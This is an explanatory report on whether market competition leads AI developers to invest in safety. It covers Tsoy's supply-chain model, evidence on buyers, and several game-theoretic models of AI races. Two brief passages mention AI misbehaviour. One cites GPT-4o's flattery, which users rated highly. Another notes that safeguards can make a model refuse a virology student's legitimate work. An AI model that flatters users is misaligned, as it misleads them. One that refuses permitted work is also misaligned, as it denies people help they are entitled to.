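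Anthropic's main evidence for imitation is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Meta published one in February 2025, after promising governments at a summit in Seoul that it would. Government pressure on all the developers at once could also lead to similar policies, and that explanation fits Meta better than imitation does.

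If developers copy one another's safety commitments, they can also copy a decision to weaken them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic said it made the change because the strongest safeguards in its earlier plan might be impossible without collective action, so even the company that promotes the race to the top doesn't expect it to be enough.

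Dario Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes that harder to bear. This suggests that some of this work does not pay for itself. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and favours binding rules, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives".

### Tsoy's model: who pays for a safer model?

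A safer model is worth money to both the developer that sells it and the companies that use it, so each side has some reason to leave the safety work to the other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates what happens when all of them care only about profit.

In the model, one developer sells access to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves on staff, but sometimes it does something harmful, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses customers' trust or pays a penalty, while the developer pays nothing. The companies act in this order:

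1. The developer enters the market and decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per booking is

*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of safety, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The effective amount is the agency's own data plus the developer's, with the developer's counting for less because it is less specific to the agency's work.

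For example, an agency might have 100,000 bookings a year, with *a* = $10, *b* = $4, *β* = 0.5 and *n* measured in thousands of examples.

| Effective examples | Cost per booking | Avoidable accident costs per year | Saved per extra 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $14.00 | $400,000 | – |
| 4,000 | $12.00 | $200,000 | $66,667 |
| 16,000 | $11.00 | $100,000 | $8,333 |
| 64,000 | $10.50 | $50,000 | $1,042 |
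| 256,000 | $10.25 | $25,000 | $130 |

Halving avoidable accident costs takes four times as much data. If 1,000 examples cost the agency $2,000, it should stop at about 21,500 examples, where the next 1,000 would save only what they cost. It would still have about $86,000 a year in avoidable accident costs, because preventing more of them would cost more than it saved.

#### Competition between the firms that use the model

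Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. The company gains from this, but for the industry as a whole the customers only move from one company to another.

The size of this effect depends on the number of firms and how similar their products are. With four agencies and a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, each agency values a cost reduction three times as highly as the industry as a whole does. If each chooses 21,500 examples, a cartel of the four would choose about 10,400. The best level for the agencies, the developer and travellers together would be about 20,100, leaving aside any harm to travellers that the agencies don't pay for. Competition therefore takes the agencies slightly past that level.

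More competition doesn't always mean more safety. In this example, going from two agencies to four reduces the safety data each wants by about a fifth, because each has fewer bookings to spread the cost over. Tsoy finds that making the firms' products more alike also reduces investment at first, and increases it only when the products are already very similar.

#### Why the developer may do too little

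The same safety training helps every agency, which gives the developer a reason to do a lot of it. But the developer has already paid for the training by the time it bargains over fees, and each agency pays it only part of what that agency gains. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer for more training, but they bargain separately.

Suppose the developer can generate 1,000 examples for $400 and charges each agency a flat subscription equal to half of the agency's gain. Suppose 25,000 of the developer's examples can replace 5,000 of an agency's own, and 100,000 can replace 10,000. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 would cost the developer $30,000 and save each of the four agencies $10,000, because each would need 5,000 fewer examples of its own. The developer would receive only $20,000 of the $40,000 saved, so it stops at 25,000, although the extra training would have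 left the five companies a combined $10,000 better off.

In this case the developer's decision wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because each agency makes up the difference and still reaches 21,500. The result is worse when firms can't do their own training. That may be more realistic, since few AI software makers train models further, although others can add filters or human checks. If the four agencies couldn't train, the developer would do about 60% of the training that would be best for the companies and travellers together.

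A developer's incentive to make AI safer also depends on how it charges. A fee per token adds to the cost of each booking, so an agency paying it sells less and has less to share with the developer. With token fees, the developer described earlier would stop at about 13,000 examples instead of 25,000. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees, which by this reasoning give it a weaker incentive to invest in safety than flat subscriptions would.

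#### Minimum standards

Tsoy also examines what happens if a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A standard has no effect on agencies that already meet it. If the regulator required 64,000 effective examples instead of 21,500, each agency would spend about $85,000 more on data and reduce its accident costs by about $36,000. An agency would stop using the chatbot if it was worth less to the agency than the $49,000 difference.

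A moderate standard for the developer can increase the industry's profit. Requiring 100,000 training examples would secure the training that the agencies failed to fund jointly. The developer would lose $10,000, but the agencies would gain $20,000. A much stricter standard of 900,000 examples would reduce each agency's avoidable accident costs by about 15%, but it would cost the developer $350,000, of which it would recover only about $92,000. If the developer had been earning less than the difference of about $258,000, it would leave the market.

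In Tsoy's model, neither kind of standard reduces safety investment as long as the companies stay in the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the different result to that model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. Making the developer share the agencies' existing legal liability changes only the fees in Tsoy's model, because the developer passes the cost on.

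#### What the model leaves out

Tsoy considers only non-catastrophic errors that become less common with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that the AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business, and that regulators can enforce their standards perfectly.

Another assumption is that more safety training never makes the model less useful. But customers disagree about what counts as useful, so a developer that sells them all the same model has to serve some of them less well. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker from Anthropic said that a tool for young children might need a very harmless version of Claude, even if it was a little less helpful. A company that uses Claude to find abusive posts needs it to read and understand them. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. A model that refuses to help anyone make smallpox may also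 refuse to help a virology student.

The model is also little help in understanding the race to the top, because the competition in it is between firms that use AI. In an appendix, Tsoy adds more developers and concludes that fees would fall while safety investment stayed the same. But each firm is already matched with a developer before any safety training, so a developer can't win customers by being safer. Dario Amodei's argument depends on developers being able to win customers this way.

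### Do buyers pay for safety?

Companies that buy AI say in surveys that they care about data security and privacy. The research firm Futurum found that companies choosing an AI supplier cared most about technical expertise, closely followed by data handling and privacy controls (51%), then price (45%). Technology chiefs surveyed by Salesforce named data security and privacy as their greatest fear about AI, and reported spending 14% of their IT budgets on data security. That is a substantial share, but it covers all their systems, and Salesforce sells products that address this fear.

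Experiments with real choices are better evidence than surveys, where people don't have to act on their answers. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. AI users bid more than the label was worth to them in money, and the average bid across all participants was close to the theoretically correct amount. This suggests that people will pay for safety when they know exactly what they are getting. However, few real certificates can promise that a leak will never happen.

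Buyers of AI products have to judge safety from incomplete information. The talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems* argues that this can weaken companies' incentives to make safe products so much that they invest less in safety than is best for society. If two suppliers both describe their models as secure but only one model is, a buyer who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one.

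Customers' behaviour after a failure would be stronger evidence than surveys or experiments. If buyers pay for safety, a developer's sales should fall relative to its competitors' in the weeks after a serious incident, and fall more among banks and hospitals than among games studios. Payment data like Ramp's could be used to check this. Contracts in which customers gave up a discount for the right to leave after a security failure would also be evidence. Anthropic's short-notice contracts are weaker evidence because they let customers leave for any reason, including price.

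### Did Anthropic win on safety or on code?

Anthropic's growth looks like good news for market-driven safety, because Anthropic is the developer best known for caution. The share of businesses in Ramp's data using Anthropic rose from 7.9% in April 2025 to 34.4% a year later, according to VentureBeat. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that OpenAI had 32.3%, the first time it had fallen behind.

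The rival explanation for Anthropic's growth is that Claude was better at writing software, and the timing supports it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, but 19 months later fewer than 8% of businesses were its customers. That share then more than quadrupled in a year, and VentureBeat attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic introduced in February 2025. Anthropic's reputation for safety predated this growth and can't have improved enough in 12 months to explain it.

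The work companies use Claude for also suggests that safety is not its main attraction. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at some of the world's largest companies and found that the leading developer varied with the type of work. According to TechRadar, respondents preferred OpenAI for general chat, knowledge management and customer support, while Anthropic was gaining because of its performance in software development. If safety were the main attraction, Claude should do especially well in customer support, where the public sees rude or false answers directly.

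Individual companies' decisions fit this pattern. The design software company Figma built many of its early AI features with OpenAI's models but chose Claude for a product that turns instructions into working apps, because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Microsoft switched some Office features to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kahn, who reports both cases, argues that safety has helped Anthropic's sales but concludes that the company wins customers largely because its models perform better on tasks businesses care about. Menlo Ventures also says that "money follows capability" in this market, even though it invests in Anthropic and has a reason to praise its safety.

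Safety probably still helped Anthropic. The finance and health care customers who pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic asked for security, and independent safety tests supported their impression of Claude, according to Kahn. Buyers like these may consider only models they think are safe enough, then choose among them on performance. Safety and performance are also hard to separate when a programmer prefers Claude because it follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong file. The growth in Anthropic's share is therefore good evidence that customers want capable and reliable models, but weak evidence that they would choose a safer model over one that wrote better code. A clearer test would be whether Anthropic keeps its customers when a competitor's model is just as good at coding.

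### Which harms the market reaches

Markets reduce harm to customers more than other kinds of harm, because a developer can often sell one improvement to thousands of buyers who would otherwise bear the losses. They are much less effective at reducing errors that look like good service, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users rated highly.

When AI harms third parties, how much a company spends on safety depends on how much of the damage it bears through lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. Suppose the travel agencies' accidents hurt strangers instead, and an agency paid for only a tenth of the damage. It would stop at about 4,600 safety examples instead of 21,500, and the avoidable damage would more than double, from $0.86 to $1.86 per booking. Large, well-known companies have more to lose from bad publicity, so they are likely to pay for more safety than small, little-known ones.

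Customers' spending gives AI developers little incentive to prevent catastrophic harm, but customers sometimes buy some protection against it along with something else. A business that wants a model to keep its information confidential will pay for one that is hard to manipulate, and the same resistance can stop someone from getting instructions for a biological weapon. This helps only with dangers that resemble customers' own problems. A law firm choosing a contract-review program, for example, has no commercial reason to help pay for protecting the model from theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security at that level "currently not possible".

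## When does competition make companies cut safety?

A developer has a financial reason to cut safety when releasing earlier earns it more than it expects to lose from the added danger. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, competing firms did more safety work because accidents raised their own costs. Economists who model AI races study a different situation, in which developers compete to release early and a disaster hurts all of them, whoever caused it.

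Suppose two developers each have half of a market worth *V*. If only one of them releases its new model early, before finishing testing, it takes 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. Each early release adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that costs each developer *L*.

Releasing early gains a developer 20% of the market whatever the other does. Its share rises from 50% to 70% if the other waits, and from 30% to 50% if the other releases early too. The added danger costs it 0.05*L* on average. Releasing early therefore pays whenever

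0.2*V* > 0.05*L*, that is, when *L* < 4*V*

| One developer's expected payoff | *V* = 100, *L* = 200 | *V* = 100, *L* = 500 | *V* = 1,000, *L* = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| It releases early, the other waits | 60 | 45 | 675 |
| It waits, the other releases early | 20 | 5 | 275 |
| Both release early | 30 | 0 | 450 |

When a developer's loss from a disaster, *L*, is 200, both developers release early and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if both waited. When *L* is 500, each does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait. If the market grows tenfold to 1,000 and *L* stays at 500, both release early again. If *L* also grows tenfold, to 5,000, both still wait. A larger market therefore strengthens the incentive to release early unless the developers' own losses grow with it.

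### How much a developer can lose

Limited liability caps those losses. Shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts, so a developer worth 300 loses at most 300, even if it does 10,000 of damage. That 300 is less than the loss of 400 needed to make the developer wait when the market is worth 100.

The prospect of losing future profits, by contrast, gives companies a reason to wait. Suppose *V* is one year's profit, and a disaster would close both companies for good. Each would lose 50 a year forever, which is worth 500 today at a discount rate of 10%, so both wait. At 15% it is worth only 333, and both release early. A developer that can only raise money on expensive terms in effect uses a high discount rate, so it has less reason to protect its distant profits. If the market becomes permanently larger, future profits grow with it and the comparison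 doesn't change.

How long the advantage of an early release lasts also matters. If the winner keeps its 70% forever, *V* has to include all future profits. A developer then can't lose more than 0.7*V* in business, far short of 4*V*, so it releases early unless its managers fear a disaster for other reasons. Leads in the market for business AI have been less lasting. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's data.

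The example assumes that each early release adds to the risk. If the first release instead adds all 5 percentage points and the second adds none, a developer that expects its rival to release early can do the same at no extra risk, however large *L* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Because the catastrophe would hit both sides, the loss cancels out of each side's decision. In the modified example, a large loss still deters a developer that expects its rival to wait, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

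### The first race model and the case for cooperation

Much of this research starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the AI, and its safety level is the chance that no disaster follows.

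If the teams know one another's capabilities and gain nothing from a rival's success, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second-best team. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams shrinks the average lead. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best of *n* teams and the second best is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

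Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Teams are more careful if they would rather lose to a rival than see a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, suggests that companies might feel this way if coming second still pays reasonably well, or if a disaster would damage an economy they depend on.

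Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept more caution if it could count on the others. The authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, name five conditions that make cooperation easier. Most of them correspond to numbers in the opening example. Companies cooperate more readily if:

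- they trust one another
- all gain a lot when everyone is careful (50 each when both wait)
- a company that is careful alone loses little (it falls to 20 when *L* is 200)
- a company that breaks ranks gains little (it rises to 60)
- all lose a lot when nobody is careful (30 each)

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may be worth little. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. That would still reward speed, but it would give each company many chances to respond to what the others do.

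### When cheaper computing makes a race more dangerous

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to competitors raises a developer's chance of winning a prize. Each developer can also cause a disaster that costs all of them. The two outputs are

performance = *B* × (computing for performance)^*β*

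safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the chance that a developer does not cause a disaster, and *θ* measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model improves. *A* and *B* set how productive the developer is.

When computing becomes cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both amounts. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19%. If *θ* is 1.5, they fall by 16%, because keeping the better model as safe as the old one would take more than twice the computing for safety. For identical developers, a higher price of computing makes the race safer only if *θ* > *α* ÷ *β*.

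The effect of a larger prize depends on the same condition. Developers in the model compare the price of computing with what they might win. If the prize and the loss from a disaster both double, developers behave as if computing cost half as much. Growing AI sales would then make the race more dangerous only if the difficulty of making AI models safe rises fast enough as they improve. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does, so the direction of this effect is uncertain.

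A very large discount for one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that its competitors practically drop out and it can spend freely on safety. Smaller discounts can increase the danger, and often do when the developer receiving them is only slightly more worried about safety than its competitors. Supporting the most careful company may therefore make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model numerically for chosen values, so they are not proofs that cover every case.

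### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety, but it focuses on the number of companies. When more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing to build AGI even though they expect a net loss if they win. Suppose the first company to build AGI gains 100 if no disaster follows, while a disaster costs every company 150, including any that has dropped out. If the chance of disaster is 30%, the expected value of winning is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If more companies join and the chance rises to 50%, the expected value of winning falls to −25, but that of losing to a rival is −75. Each company therefore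 keeps racing, although all of them would be better off if none built AGI. In this example, winning becomes a net loss on average once the chance of disaster passes 40%.

"Market size" here seems to mean the number of companies, not the value of their sales. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that companies race at an expected loss because others are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they race. According to the article, giving companies more resources may improve safety when there are fewer companies. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. By this account, business customers' payments to developers could make AI safer when there are few developers and more dangerous when there are many.

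*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, a disaster happens if the least restrained developer crosses an unknown threshold, and the others add nothing to the danger. A developer with fewer restrictions has a better chance of winning. All developers end up with the same restrictions as the one that most wants to win, because being more careful would lower a developer's chance of winning without making anyone safer.

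Two competitors are usually the worst case in this model, because a small advantage changes the result most when there is only one rival to beat. Polborn's condition implies that a developer's temptation to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1) × *w* ÷ (*N* × (*N* + *w*))

where *N* is the number of developers and *w* is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe.

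| Developers | Winning is worth half the loss | Winning is worth ten times the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.450 |

If a developer would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, each competitor after the second reduces the temptation to cut safety. That assumption fits human extinction, which few people would risk for money at even odds, but it fits a company protected by limited liability less well. If the prize is ten times the company's loss, the temptation is greatest with four developers and is still slightly greater with ten than with two.

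### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Companies can also wait too long, at least from their own point of view. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two developers that can release a model now, or test it first and release it later. Once a model is released, everyone learns whether it is safe, and its developer can withdraw a dangerous one after its first accident. Tests may miss dangerous models but never flag safe ones. A developer that releases first keeps more than half the market if the other follows. The two models may also share flaws, because developers build them in similar ways.

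The table applies the model to two cases. A safe AI model earns $1 billion per period when it has no competitor, and the developers care equally about both periods.

| One developer's expected profit, $ million | Case A: reliable tests | Case B: shared flaws, weaker tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 440 | 236 |
| It releases now, the other waits | 484 | 200 |
| It waits, the other releases now | 296 | 300 |
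| Both release now | 390 | 250 |

In case A, tests catch every dangerous model, so nobody needs to learn from an accident. Each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one would cost a sole seller $4.5 billion in liability. The two developers would earn the most in total if both waited. But the first to release keeps 70% of the market, so each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release now and end up with $390 million instead of $440 million.

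If the first mover kept only 60%, two outcomes would be stable. Each developer would wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it expected the other to release. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both release a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first mover kept 55%, both would wait.

In case B, the two models are either both safe or both dangerous. There is a 25% chance that they are dangerous, and tests miss 15% of dangerous models. The liability is $4 billion and the first mover keeps 60%. Each developer would like the other to release first, because it could then learn whether its own model is safe without risking the liability itself. So both wait, although both would earn more if both released.

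Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging only by the companies' profits. The public may be better off if the companies wait, because a company's liability can be far smaller than the harm it does. Companies can also learn from an accident only if the world recovers from it. The race in case A therefore matters more for catastrophic harm, although it depends on the first mover keeping a large share. Shared flaws make this race more likely because two similar models are more often both safe, which leaves their developers competing for the later market.

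### When profit-seeking developers slow down unaided

Developers that can watch one another over time may slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that continuously choose how fast to improve their models. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the most advanced model is beyond what safety research can handle. It would end both companies' profits for good, and it may become more likely as the gap widens.

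Each company can race at top speed or slow down to keep pace with safety research. Suppose racing raises a company's own profit at a rate of 60% a year and lowers its rival's profit at 50% a year, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If both companies race instead of slowing down, each gains half of the net 10%, or 5% a year of extra profit growth. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up half of the 60%, or 30% a year. The outcome depends on how the 5% and 30% rates compare with the yearly rate of disaster during a race.

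| Yearly rate of disaster | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Racing is stable; keeping to the safe pace permanently is not |
| 5% to 30% | Either both race or both keep to the safe pace |
| Above 30% | Racing at all times is no longer stable; pacing is |

The general cut-offs are (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, *a* is the rate at which racing raises a company's own profit, and *b* is the rate at which racing lowers its rival's profit. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, so companies slow down at lower levels of danger.

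In the middle range, both companies would prefer to slow down (at its lower edge, they are indifferent), but they may race anyway because each expects the other to race. The range is wide when most of a company's gain comes at its rival's expense, as in this example.

A company that agrees to slow down could still race in secret with an unreleased model and gain a lead before its rival notices and responds. At a disaster rate of 10% a year and a discount rate of 15%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that both companies will keep to the safe pace only if neither can hide its progress for more than about 22 months. At a disaster rate of 6%, the limit is about 5 months. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make slowing down worthwhile.

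An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the problem of trust. In its model, a company that stops developing can't start again, and it may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, the companies always race until disaster. When it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

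More transparency can at first discourage companies from stopping. A company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and the rival may be waiting too. Even faster detection solves this, because each company then knows that if it stops, the other will respond almost immediately.

Both papers assume only two companies, and Fudenberg and Koh's, the later one, also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. If racing takes researchers and computing away from safety, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it is more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to the US and China. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar trade-off for governments, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they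 think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

### How much is the prize and how much the shared danger?

A developer goes faster than the industry as a whole would choose because speed helps it win sales from competitors and because those competitors bear part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each factor contributes in a race between three developers.

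Gan's scenario starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs the risk from each dangerous model.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. If the industry chose one speed for everyone, it would accept a month's delay that reduced the accumulated danger by 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the danger from its own research, so it needs three times as much, or 0.75%. It also loses ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5%:

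3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 8.25%

In the formula, 7.5% is how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and 0.5 is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth at the end. A racing developer therefore rejects almost every delay that the industry as a whole would accept.

| | Computing used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
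| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone reduces it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each developer already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the reduction. The average of these two shares is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

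The order matters because each force strengthens the other. In the opening example, a developer that counted its rival's losses as well as its own would release early only when *L* is below 2*V*. When *L* is between 2*V* and 4*V*, a developer releases early only because both forces are present.

These percentages can't show that the prize drives real developers, because Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing into capability research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that presents the figure as a judgment. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophe of only 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume such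 a rapid takeoff. The model is better evidence for how the forces interact than for how large they are.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace the rule would set, the others cut their research only from 50% of computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve. Developers also offset some of the benefit of more safety work by going faster. When all three put 25% of their computing into safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

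### Why the models disagree

The models differ most on the number of competitors and on whether developers should know what their rivals have built.

| Model | More competitors | Larger prizes | Hidden capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | More danger | Not the focus | Less danger |
| Jensen and colleagues | Main results cover two | More danger if safety gets harder fast enough | Not studied |
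| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | Extra resources help with few companies, harm with many | Not the focus |
| Polborn | Less danger after the second, if the prize is small | More danger | Not studied |
| Choi and colleagues | Covers two | A larger first-mover share makes a race likelier | Not the focus |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Covers two | No change if all profits rise equally | Harder to slow down |
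| Gan | More danger | More danger if the prize outgrows the rest of the business | Immediate publication slows the race |

Polborn's result about the number of developers depends on the assumption that only the least careful one matters. If every developer can cause its own disaster, a new competitor adds danger even if it makes the others slightly more careful. In the main version of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. In another version, each added developer brings a fixed amount of danger of its own. Each may then do less capability research as the number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Several companies now train advanced models separately, and any of them could make a serious mistake, so the assumption that every developer can cause a disaster seems closer to reality than Polborn's.

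The models disagree about prizes because they differ in what developers stand to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster destroys all future profits, so doubling every profit also doubles the loss and leaves the decision unchanged. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 49% when the winner gets a quarter of the industry's value to 81% when it gets three quarters. The effect of sales growth on safety therefore depends less on total growth than on how much of it a developer can gain by being first. Developers have more to protect when they all share steady growth, but a contest for one dominant position gives them more to gain by winning.

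Hidden capabilities have opposite effects because the models let developers use what they learn in different ways. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, each team makes a single choice, so it can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can respond to what it sees, and fear of that response discourages its rival from racing. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Emery-Xu and co-authors in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the danger, except in a fierce race where cutting safety almost guarantees victory.

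Developers compete month after month, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for most of their products. If one developer came close to building an AI that would permanently decide the competition, its rivals might have no later chance to respond, and the older model would fit better.

Gan argues for openness on different grounds. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research created for the shared technology. In the model, they would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

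The models also differ on whether one company's restraint leads others to slow down. The UChicago Harris article says that a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without winning it. If it is worth less, they speed up.

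## What do experiments and other industries show about competition and safety?

New York garages with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass cars that should have failed their emissions tests. But US air travel kept getting safer after the government let airlines compete on fares and routes in 1978. The two industries differ in who gets hurt when a company is careless and in who would notice.

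Industry records rarely show what the same companies would have done under other conditions. Experiments can change one condition at a time. Two papers from 2026 report experiments on AI races, one with people and one with language models.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked them to act as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

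Playing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which would lose them all their earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

A race at a maximum risk of 60% might go like this:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A's steps so far | B's steps so far | A earns | B earns |
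| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A wins by half a step and, including the prize, has 109.4 units, or £2.19. But A chose Unsafe in half the rounds, so A has a 30% chance of losing everything and will get £1.53 on average. B keeps 7.6 units, about 15p.

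If A had chosen Safe in round 4, the players would have tied, and A could have expected only 93p. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that one Unsafe choice would have raised A's expected earnings from 81p to £1.20. But if both players race, they can end up worse off. Over six rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get £1.12 each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 50p each at a maximum risk of 60%, and 12p at 90%.

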